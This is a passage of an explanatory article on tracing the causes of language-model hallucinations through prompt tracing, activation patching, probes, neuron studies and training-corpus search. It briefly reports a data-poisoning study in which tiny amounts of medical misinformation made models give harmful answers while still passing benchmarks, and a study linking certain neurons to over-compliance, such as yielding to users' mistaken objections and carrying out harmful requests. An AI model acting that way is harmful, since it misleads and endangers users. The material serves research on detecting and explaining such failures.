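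The tracing score also varied widely by question type. For Llama-70B, it ranged from 18.7 on questions with false assumptions to 86.8 on questions that asked the model to count and list things. The second score is high partly because the method counts a phrase as a reproduced error even where the phrase is correct. Asked which planets have an "l" in their names, Llama-70B wrongly included Neptune. Given a test prompt built from the trigger "planets", "contains" and "letter", it listed planets with a "t" and again included Neptune, this time correctly. An investigator should therefore read the new answers and count only those that repeat the false claim.

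### From a trigger to a pattern in the training data

OLMo-7B has an open pretraining corpus, Dolma, so Sun and colleagues could compare its triggers with the text it learned from. They divided the corpus into about 400 million documents of 4,096 tokens each. For every trigger and false phrase, they calculated

$$\frac{\text{documents containing the trigger and then the false phrase}}{\text{documents containing the trigger}}$$

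They then compared this fraction with how often the trigger made the model repeat the false phrase. The correlation was 0.72, so triggers that appeared more often with the false phrase in the corpus also tended to produce it in the model. This supports the idea that the model learned these patterns during training.

This result can't identify a responsible document, partly because the fraction describes the whole corpus. Suppose 50,000 documents contain a trigger and 20,000 of them also contain the false phrase, a fraction of 0.4. Removing one of those 20,000 would lower the fraction by only about 0.00001. The model could have learned the association from any large subset of the 20,000.

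A document matches if it contains the tokens in the right order, with any amount of text between them, so it doesn't have to contain a false statement. A page could match because it mentions Australia's capital in one paragraph and Sydney's beaches in another. Investigators can use corpus search tools to find and read such pages.

The correlation also describes a general tendency across many triggers, so it doesn't establish that the corpus pattern explains any particular error. The researchers did not retrain OLMo-7B with the matching text removed. Their evidence about the prompt is stronger because they changed the prompt and observed the effect.

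### Why the scores can't be added together

Sun and colleagues also use the association score to explain how different parts of a prompt combine. For a complete prompt $s'$, they derive

$$\log P(\tilde{o} \mid s') = \log P(\tilde{o}) + \sum_{\tilde{s} \text{ in } s'} \Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s})$$

The sum covers every subsequence of the prompt. If the formula held in practice, an investigator could add up the scores and calculate how much each group of words contributed. But the derivation assumes that subsequences occur independently, both in general and among cases where the false phrase appears.

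Subsequences of the same prompt can't be independent, because they overlap. A prompt that contains "New York" always contains "New" and "York". Suppose a false phrase appears in 1% of all outputs and in 20% of outputs when the prompt contains "New York", and that the two words never appear apart. Then "New", "York" and "New York" each have a score of $\ln 20$. Adding the three scores is equivalent to multiplying 1% by 20 three times, which gives an impossible probability of 8,000%. The correct figure is 20%, because all three scores measure the same effect.

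Sun and colleagues support the assumption with a theorem that a transformer can represent different subsequences as nearly perpendicular vectors. This would help a model distinguish the subsequences internally, but it doesn't make them occur independently in text. The theorem also describes a network with specially chosen weights, which training may not produce. They present this part of their account as an intuitive perspective, not a rigorous proof.

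The tracing procedure measures each candidate's score directly from the altered prompts, so it doesn't depend on the formula. An investigator can use it to find a trigger, but shouldn't convert the scores into shares of responsibility.

Comparing the scores of the false and true answers may still be informative. Sun and colleagues suggest that a much higher score for the false answer indicates a misleading association, while two scores near zero mean the model has learned little about either answer. The comparison assumes that the two answers are about equally common overall. If "Sydney" appears far more often than "Canberra" whatever the prompt, the model may favour it even when the scores are equal.

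### Finding the faulty step in a longer process

Many systems use a language model several times to produce an answer. One system might summarise 50 articles separately, merge the summaries and then write an answer from the merged text. By removing passages from the final prompt, an investigator may trace the error only as far as a summary that the model wrote earlier. Badave, Borse and colleagues note in *Beyond Final Answers* that most hallucination benchmarks still evaluate only the final output and so miss failures in the intermediate steps.

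*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents a method for finding the step that introduced an unsupported claim. The method requires a record of every intermediate text and the texts used to produce it. It splits the final answer into separate claims and works backwards. For each claim, a language model selects relevant sentences from the texts used in the last step, then judges whether they fully support the claim, do not fully support it or are inconclusive.

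The method then moves back a step. If the texts supported the claim or were inconclusive, it checks only the inputs to the texts that supplied relevant sentences. If they didn't support the claim, it checks the inputs to all the texts, in case it missed something. The search ends when it reaches the original documents or after a chosen number, $q$, of unsupported verdicts in a row.

For an unsupported claim, VeriTrail finds the last point in this backward search where the claim was fully supported. The texts that supplied the support contain the claim, but their own inputs do not, so the step that produced them probably introduced it. Suppose a final answer calls Sydney the capital of Australia. The merged text and one article summary do too, but the article says only that Sydney is the largest city. VeriTrail would attribute the error to the step that summarised the article. If neither the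 merged text nor anything earlier supported the claim, it would attribute the error to the final step. It can't identify a step if the verdicts were all inconclusive or a mixture of inconclusive and unsupported.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers about 1,479 news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of supported and unsupported claims that a method judges correctly. With $q$ set to 1, VeriTrail scored 84.6% on the books and 83.0% on the news. The best alternative, which retrieved relevant source passages and checked each claim directly, scored 76.5% and 74.0%.

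The choice of $q$ involves a trade-off between catching more unsupported claims and flagging fewer supported ones. On the news answers, stopping after one unsupported verdict caught 89.8% of unsupported claims, but only 55.1% of the flagged claims were unsupported. Requiring three in a row caught only 55.9% of unsupported claims, but 84.5% of the flagged claims were unsupported. An investigator who plans to check every flagged claim by hand might prefer the lower setting.

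Of the unsupported claims VeriTrail correctly detected in the book summaries, it attributed 47% to the intermediate step that merged summaries, 32% to the final step and 20% to the first summaries. Different versions of the method gave similar distributions. The researchers did not check these attributions against human judgements, so the accuracy figures measure how well VeriTrail detects unsupported claims, not how often it finds the right step. VeriTrail can also miss context. In one case it selected a sentence about falling sales of Nike clothing but not the heading "North America" several lines above, and so rejected a correct claim about that region.

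VeriTrail tests whether the source documents support a claim, not whether the claim is true. If a source article calls Sydney the capital of Australia and every later step repeats the error, the method will judge the claim fully supported. The investigator could still use its record of the supporting sentences to trace the claim back to the article.

Tracing a claim to a step doesn't show that the step caused the error. To test this, the investigator can correct the false sentence in the intermediate text and rerun only the later steps several times. If "Sydney" disappears from the final answers, the false sentence was a source of the error. The investigator can then change the prompt for the step that produced the sentence by removing passages, rewording instructions or swapping names.

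## Tracing the error through attention and stored knowledge

Changing the prompt can identify the words that trigger an error, but it doesn't show how the network processes them. With an open model, an investigator can also read and alter the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model computes an answer. This helps show whether the network failed to retrieve the correct fact, retrieved it but gave a different answer, or copied a false statement from the prompt.

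### How a transformer recalls a fact

Much of this work builds on *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe how models successfully recall facts. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which name a subject and a relation and leave the model to supply the attribute, here "Apple". They tested two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

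A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the text, and each layer adds two terms to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, and $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the feed-forward part. Because the network adds these terms together, researchers can delete or replace one and then run the rest.

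Recall begins at the last token of the subject, where the early feed-forward layers add information associated with the subject. Geva and colleagues read this information with the logit lens, which converts the vector at that position into token scores using the matrix that the model normally applies only after its final layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top-scoring tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Deleting the output of early feed-forward layers at this position cut the share of subject-related tokens among the top 50 by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when attention's output was deleted.

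Information about the relation then moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token. Finally, attention in the upper layers draws the matching attribute from the subject's vector to that position. For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward layers. For a question about Australia's capital, the early layers might bring up Canberra, Sydney and kangaroos, and attention would have to select Canberra.

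The evidence for this order comes from attention knockout, which stops one position from attending to another. When the researchers blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt reduced that probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. They blocked attention in several consecutive layers at a time because information can still move between positions before or after any single layer.

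Other model families may store facts in different parts of the network. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but that factual associations in Qwen-type models are more concentrated in attention. An investigator therefore has to test both the feed-forward layers and attention in the model that made the error.

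### Restoring one component at a time

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how the answer changes. To apply it to a false answer, an investigator takes four steps:

1. Find two closely matched prompts, one that produces "Sydney" and one that produces "Canberra". Their tokens should line up, and neither prompt should contain the word "Canberra", or the patch could simply carry that word across.
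2. Run both prompts and save the activations of every component at every position.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved output from the successful run. All later layers then recompute.
4. Record the new probabilities, and repeat for other layers and positions.

A convenient measure is the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities:

$$D = \ln \frac{P(\text{Sydney})}{P(\text{Canberra})}$$

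$D$ is positive when the model favours "Sydney". The share of the gap that a patch restores is

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{failing}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{failing}} - D_{\text{successful}}}$$

The table gives an invented example in which only these two answers have any probability.

| Run | $D$ | Share restored | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing prompt | 1.0 | 0% | 27% |
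| Failing prompt, early feed-forward output at "Australia" replaced | 0.7 | 10% | 33% |
| Failing prompt, late attention output at the last position replaced | −1.4 | 80% | 80% |
| Successful prompt | −2.0 | 100% | 88% |

Correcting the answer by replacing late attention's output does not by itself show that late attention failed. The replacement comes from the successful run and reflects everything the earlier layers did there, so it can also repair a fault that arose much earlier. The small effect of the early patch makes a late failure more likely. However, enrichment is spread over many layers, so the investigator should replace several early layers together before ruling them out.

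For the same reason, the shares don't add up to 100% and can't be read as the percentage of the error each component caused. Patching in the opposite direction is a useful check. If copying the late attention output from the failing run into the successful run produces "Sydney", that output is enough to cause the error there.

### Facts never retrieved and facts not selected

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses the account by Geva's team to divide errors into two kinds. In an enrichment failure, the early feed-forward layers don't retrieve the correct answer. In an extraction failure, those layers retrieve it, but attention doesn't select it.

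The researchers gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts. For each wrong answer, they applied the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token. They classified the error as an extraction failure if the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, and as an enrichment failure otherwise.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
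|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Pythia and GPT-J had similar accuracy but nearly opposite splits between the kinds of failure, so a model's error rate is a poor guide to which kind is more common.

Yu and colleagues then tested the division with a form of activation patching that needs only one prompt. They added random noise to the subject's token embeddings and kept the noise that made the model favour the true answer over the false one. They wanted to see whether activations from this corrected run would reduce the error, though their paper is inconsistent about which run received the activations. Early feed-forward layers had the largest effect on enrichment failures, and late attention had the largest effect on extraction failures. This supports the division, but noise could also make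 the model favour the true answer by weakening the subject's link to the false one, without restoring normal recall.

In extraction failures, the subject's embedding was more strongly associated with the false answer than with the true one (1.69 against 1.17), which is consistent with a misleading association. Both associations were weaker in enrichment failures. Noise left the model's preference unchanged 86% of the time in enrichment failures and 45% of the time in extraction failures. The paper also describes models as less certain when enrichment fails, but the average entropy it reports is lower for enrichment failures (4.54) than for extraction failures (4.76), so uncertainty about the next token is a poor way to tell them apart.

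The 1% cutoff is the weakest part of the method. It may be too loose. In Llama-2 it admits 320 tokens, and "Canberra" could be among them because it often appears near "Australia", even if the model has no usable link between Canberra and the word "capital". The cutoff may also be too strict. Geva and colleagues found that the attributes that attention successfully extracted in GPT-2 had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector, outside the top 1% of that model's vocabulary. This suggests that a model can recall a fact that doesn't rank especially high at the subject. The figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Geva and colleagues ranked tokens in the full vector, whereas Yu and colleagues took the best rank from any feed-forward output.

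The logit lens is also least accurate in early layers, where enrichment happens. Newer tools estimate how an intermediate activation affects later computation instead of treating it as if it came from the final layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report the preliminary result that one such tool, the J++ lens, revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. An investigator who classifies an error this way today should try more than one lens and several cutoffs, and trust the label only if it stays the same across them.

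### False statements in the prompt

A model may also have stored the correct fact but repeat a falsehood from its prompt. Attention is an obvious possible cause because it carries information from the prompt to the answer. Sadi and colleagues tested its role by comparing Pythia models with Mamba models, which use state-space layers instead of attention. They formed five pairs, and the two models in each pair were similar in size and shared a training corpus and a tokenizer.

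The researchers tested 111 facts, about half of them national capitals and the rest chemical symbols, currencies, authors, painters and planets. Each false statement appeared at the beginning, middle or end of a 9-line or 31-line text of unrelated true statements. This gave six versions of each fact, or 666 tests per model. They set aside the smallest pair of models because those models often couldn't read a planted line at all.

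| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Falsehoods repeated by Pythia, of 666 | Falsehoods repeated by Mamba, of 666 | Same comparison on facts both knew, 31-line texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 | 427 | 80 and 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 | 542 | 73 and 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 | 186 | 235 and 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 | 566 | 264 and 210 of 279 |

At 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia repeated the falsehood in 90 tests where Mamba did not, and Mamba repeated it in 6 where Pythia did not. Without a supporting text, the two models did equally badly, but their scores of 3 out of 200 on obscure questions were too close to zero to show much of a difference.

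The researchers checked two simpler explanations for Mamba's resistance to the falsehoods. To check whether Mamba just knew more of the facts, they counted only facts that both models knew, and the gap between the models remained. To check whether Mamba could read the planted line at all, they planted true statements about facts the models didn't know, so that a correct answer could come only from the text. In 31-line texts, the 790-million-parameter Mamba answered 14 of 14 such questions correctly and the 2.8-billion-parameter version 7 of 8.

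The reading control is reassuring but limited, because it covers only eight facts at the largest size and Mamba may read a line less reliably when it conflicts with a stored fact. Mamba was also more likely to ignore falsehoods in the middle of a text than at either end, and more likely to ignore falsehoods about authors and chemical symbols than about capitals. The difference between subjects suggests that strong stored associations, such as the one between *Pride and Prejudice* and Jane Austen, helped it resist falsehoods.

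These results don't isolate the effect of attention, because Pythia and Mamba also differ in training settings and in other parts of their layers. Architecture doesn't fully determine the outcome either. The 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba repeated 186 falsehoods and the 2.8-billion-parameter version repeated 566, a bigger difference than the one between Pythia and Mamba at the larger size.

An investigator can test attention within a single transformer by using attention knockout on the planted line. If blocking access to that line across a range of layers changes the answer from "Sydney" to "Canberra", the error depended on attention to the planted line. Blocking an unrelated line of the same length provides a control.

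### Correct answers that don't reach the output

A model's activations can contain evidence about the correct answer even when its output is wrong. Researchers look for this evidence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from the activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

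How well a probe detects errors depends on where it reads the activations. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the most useful position is the end of "Hartford". On trivia questions, moving the probe from the end of the sentence to the end of the answer raised the AUROC for an instruction-tuned Mistral model from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on token probabilities scored 0.75.

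The researchers then drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and chose the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. This made little difference on questions the model already usually answered correctly. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model usually answered wrongly or divided its answers among several possibilities. The activations therefore helped identify correct answers that the model rarely gave.

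For an individual error, the investigator would compare the probe's scores for "Canberra" and "Sydney". A much higher score for "Canberra" is evidence against missing knowledge, but the probe may rely on a shortcut. It learned from answers that people or programs had marked right or wrong, so it may, for example, give famous names low scores if they were often wrong in its training set. It may also fail on unfamiliar tasks. When Orgad and colleagues tested their probes on other datasets, the probes rarely did better than token probabilities except on tasks that required similar skills.

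The third weakness is that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use. An investigator can test for this by shifting the activations in the direction the probe associates with correct answers and checking whether the output changes. The steering experiments by Simhi's group took a similar approach and worked best when the model could already produce the fact under other prompts.

Probes are also worse at identifying the errors that are hardest to catch by rerunning. Orgad and colleagues trained another set of probes to predict how a model's answers would vary across 30 samples. The probes' AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for recognising questions that produced many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer.

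### Why the model answered at all

Why a model said "Sydney" is a separate question from why it answered instead of declining. In 2025, Anthropic investigated the second question in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features was active, and these features seem to be on by default whenever a user asks something. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for known people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features.

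The researchers tested this account by manipulating the known-answer features. Activating them made the model name an apparently random sport for Batkin, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model produce words that suggested uncertainty.

The same mechanism may explain a natural error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised Karpathy's name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. The choice of title probably has a separate explanation, which is that Karpathy and the paper are both well known in deep learning.

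This makes the known-entity features a source of the false statement, but suppressing them only produces a refusal, so they can't explain why the correct title was missing. An investigator who finds such features active should ask the model related questions to see whether it has stored the fact.

Anthropic also acknowledged that this circuit is only a partial explanation. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be far stronger than natural activations. In separate work from August 2025, Anthropic found that asking the model to play a child increased the activity of an "I don't know" feature even when the model could normally answer the question. The feature's activity therefore isn't a direct measure of missing knowledge.

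### Neurons linked to false answers

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons, the units within feed-forward layers, that are associated with errors. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each neuron contributed to right and wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained a classifier that kept only the most predictive neurons, less than 0.1% of the total. In six models, the classifier correctly labelled 70% to 84% of trivia answers, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

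Gao and colleagues then scaled the activity of these neurons between zero and three times its normal level. Higher activity generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, give in to a user's mistaken objection and carry out harmful requests. The researchers call this over-compliance and suggest that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply rather than particular false facts. The same neurons also predicted errors in the models' base versions, which suggests that they originate in pretraining.

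A later replication gives more support to the claim that certain neurons predict hallucinations than to the claim that they cause them. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter version of the method to two models with 4 billion parameters. Detection worked well on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but poorly on general web questions, where it was 0.61 to 0.63. Switching off the selected neurons changed accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points in one model and 0.9 in the other.

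Accuracy decreased in both cases. If the neurons mainly produced false answers, switching them off should have made the models more accurate. The scoring rules counted refusals as wrong, so the models may have declined more often, as the over-compliance account predicts. Either way, switching off the neurons did not produce more correct answers.

Cavus and colleagues also found that 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron that the method had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of classifier tends to keep one and discard the rest, and the choice can be arbitrary. Changing the sample of training answers or the form of the classifier often produced a different list of neurons.

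Gao's team reported that their neurons also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things, although the classifier for one Llama model did worse than random neurons on the questions about invented things. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) tested transfer across six subject areas in five models and found that the average AUROC fell from 0.783 within an area to 0.563 across areas. A neuron from a published list may therefore help flag a suspicious answer in a similar subject, but it is weak evidence about the source of a particular error.

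### What a trace through the network can establish

Attention weights alone aren't causal evidence, although diagrams of them are a popular way to explain an answer. An attention weight determines how much of one position's vector flows to another, but the effect on the answer also depends on what the vector contains. If a word has a weight of 0.7 and its vector would raise the score of "Sydney" by 0.1 at full weight, it adds only 0.07. Another word with a weight of 0.2, whose vector would raise the score by 3 at full weight, adds 0.6. Attention weights were also a poor guide to triggers in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Patching and knockout provide better evidence because they change the computation and measure the effect.

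Even a successful intervention doesn't show where the model stores a fact. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Hase and others changed a model's facts by editing weights outside the places that tracing had identified. An investigator may therefore find a component that can correct the answer without finding the weights that made it wrong.

Two leading research teams have turned away from seeking complete explanations of how large models work. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less of what happens inside them. A year earlier,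 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Neither decision rules out useful explanations of single errors, because these require far less than a complete map of the network.

A component that carries an error may only reflect the training data. Suppose patching shows that early feed-forward layers at "Australia" raise the score of "Sydney", and changing those layers removes the error. The layers are then a source of the error. But training set their weights, and different documents might have led to different weights, so the documents may be a source too. Pages that falsely call Sydney the capital could have the same effect on the network as accurate pages that often mention Sydney with Australia, so an investigator has to look at the training text to tell them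 apart.

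## Searching the training corpus for false, missing and misleading text

An investigator who searches a model's training corpus for the source of a false answer may find text that makes the false claim, little or no text that gives the true one, or accurate text that mentions the wrong answer far more often than the right one. Any of these can make a model say "Sydney", but they produce different counts in a search.

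### False text

*TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false statement that is likely under the training distribution. A model trained to predict human writing will tend to repeat misconceptions that people often write down. The dataset has 817 questions in 38 categories designed to elicit such statements, but some may expose other weaknesses, such as difficulty with unusual syntax. A wrong answer about a common misconception is a good reason to search the corpus for false text, but it doesn't prove that false text caused the error.

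Experiments that control the training data provide stronger evidence. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a popular dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as uncorrupted models on standard medical benchmarks. An investigator therefore can't rule out false text as the cause of an error just because it makes up a tiny share of the corpus or because the model scores well on benchmarks.

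False text can also have effects that a direct question misses. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones, partly through a task called Guess the Capital. Further training on true text restored the correct fact but not the decisions that the model had based on the false one. A second test used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson even when the training text gave the number as 24 rather than the inflated figure. Searching only for a wrong number could miss text like this.

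False claims may do more damage when they agree with each other. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The main measure was the correct solution's share of the probability:

$$\frac{c}{c + w_1 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are its probabilities for all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would give correct solutions a share of 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, gave them a share of 59.0% when the errors were random, so it had partly filtered those errors out. When every error followed one consistent false rule, the share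 was 48.8%, or 49.3% among solutions of equal length, so the model had not filtered out the consistent errors.

A false claim about Australia's capital resembles a consistent error, because most people who get it wrong name the same city. The comparison is loose, since the models were small and worked on mathematics. One other consistent rule gave a share of 55.6%, so consistency doesn't always prevent filtering.

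### Facts the corpus rarely states

A model can also get a fact wrong because its training data contains too little text about it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM rose from 25% to more than 55% as the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000.

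People who could read the relevant background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not harder in themselves.

They also tested the effect directly by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document that matched a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that originally had many matching documents. It changed little on questions with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which may account for some of the fall.

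### Why accurate text still leaves errors

An accurate corpus would not prevent errors about rare facts. Kalai and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from any pattern. Their proof extends an earlier result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to include prompts and "I don't know" answers. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, whose truth follows from underlying rules.

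The central quantity is the singleton rate, $sr = S/N$, where $N$ is the number of statements of this kind in the training data and $S$ is the number that answer a question appearing only once. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 birthday statements, with one each for 200 people and eight each for another 100. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, although two-thirds of the people appear only once.

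This rate is a Good-Turing estimate, like the one that corrects semantic entropy for small samples. It estimates the chance that the next statement will be about someone new. In the example, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people the corpus never mentioned. A model asked about those people can only guess or decline, and nearly every guess will be wrong. The predicted errors are therefore mainly about people missing from the corpus, not those it mentions once.

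Kalai and colleagues show that, with at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \geq sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model gives answers that it rates above a certain probability and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is usually small after pretraining, because otherwise simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

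In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that has been pretrained but not tuned further) should give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. This leaves out the correction terms, which matter when the data is limited. With a singleton rate of 20% and $\delta = 0$, the full formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% for 100 million statements but only 7.7% for one million.

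Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can come close to this bound, with perfect calibration and an error rate near the singleton rate. To do much better, a model has to give up calibration, for instance by declining to answer more often than writers do in the training text. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator could avoid errors entirely by saying "I don't know" to any question it can't answer with them.

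*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* reports that in simulations by Miao and Kearns, varying the amount of novel material in the training set changed the rate of false answers as the theory predicted. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) concludes that repeating some training examples could reduce false answers by making the model less calibrated.

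The bound describes an average over many questions, so it can't show whether missing text caused a particular error, but it helps an investigator judge when that is plausible. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that language models rarely make mistakes about country capitals because every capital appears repeatedly in the training data. If a large model calls Sydney the capital of Australia, a shortage of text about Canberra is unlikely to be the cause.

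### Accurate text that favours the wrong answer

Accurate text can mislead a model when it mentions a subject alongside a wrong answer more often than alongside the right one. Ni and colleagues compared three possible predictors of accuracy: the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the correct answer, and how often the two appear together. How often they appear together had the strongest correlation with accuracy when the other two predictors were held constant.

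Zhang and colleagues, whose experiments on synthetic text showed common associations displacing rare ones, found the same logarithmic pattern in pretrained open models. They caution that fact frequencies are less exact in real training data, because nobody can list every wording of a common or rare fact there.

A strong association can produce an error even when the model has learned the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a detail that ruled one out. For example, a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. A model might still answer Einstein because so much text connects him with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error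 rate ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the two names were the only options.

Many of these errors occurred even though the same model correctly answered separate questions about the deciding facts, which is evidence against missing knowledge as the cause. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to uneven frequencies in the training data. This part of their explanation is a mathematical model of how such errors could arise. They did not count how often the associations appear in the models' training corpora, which are not public.

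Text searches provide evidence about real corpora. For example, Sun and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between how often triggers and false phrases appeared together in OLMo-7B's training data and how well the triggers worked.

### What to search for

The investigator needs an index of the data that trained the model in question, including the data for later tuning. The search then has five steps:

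1. Search for the false claim exactly as the model wrote it.
2. Search for other wordings, such as "Australia's capital, Sydney" and "the Australian capital is Sydney", with variations in capitals and spacing.
3. Search for the true claim in the same set of wordings, so that the two counts are comparable.
4. Count the documents that mention Australia and Sydney together, and those that mention Australia and Canberra together.
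5. Read a random sample of the matches from each search.

Searching for documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer matters because the frequency of either one alone can mislead. Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both, counts of either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy.

The table gives invented counts for a small corpus to show what each pattern might look like.

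| Documents that… | False text | Rare fact | Skewed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Sydney the capital | 900 | 0 | 3 |
| Call Canberra the capital | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Mention Australia and Sydney | 14,000 | 40 | 40,000 |
| Mention Australia and Canberra | 12,000 | 5 | 4,000 |

Real counts are often less clear. A corpus may contain both hundreds of false pages and a strong imbalance between the two cities, and there is no fixed ratio at which a model starts to get the answer wrong.

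It is essential to read the matches because text can match a search without making the false claim. "Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia" contains the false statement but doesn't claim it is true. "Sydney is the capital of New South Wales" is true and matches a search for "Sydney is the capital". If a search returns 600 matches and 10 of a random sample of 50 make the false claim, the best estimate is that 120 of the 600 matches do, with a 95% interval of roughly 60 to 200.

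Matches for a pair of names also need checking. When Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a question, 33% contained enough information to answer it, 27% contained some relevant information, and the rest were irrelevant.

### How a search covers trillions of tokens

Reading a trillion tokens for every query would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine that avoids this with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the corpus.

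A suffix is all the text from a given position to the end. In the corpus "Sydney is big. Canberra is small.", the suffixes in alphabetical order begin with "big", "Canberra", "is big", "is small", "small" and "Sydney". Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with the same phrase next to each other, like the two that begin with "is". To count a phrase, the program therefore only has to find the first and last entries that begin with it. It finds each one by repeatedly halving the part of the list where the entry could be, which takes about 40 steps in a list of a trillion entries.

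The index takes seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its place in the sorted list. The index for a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens therefore takes about 32 terabytes, but the program can read it from disk without loading it all into memory.

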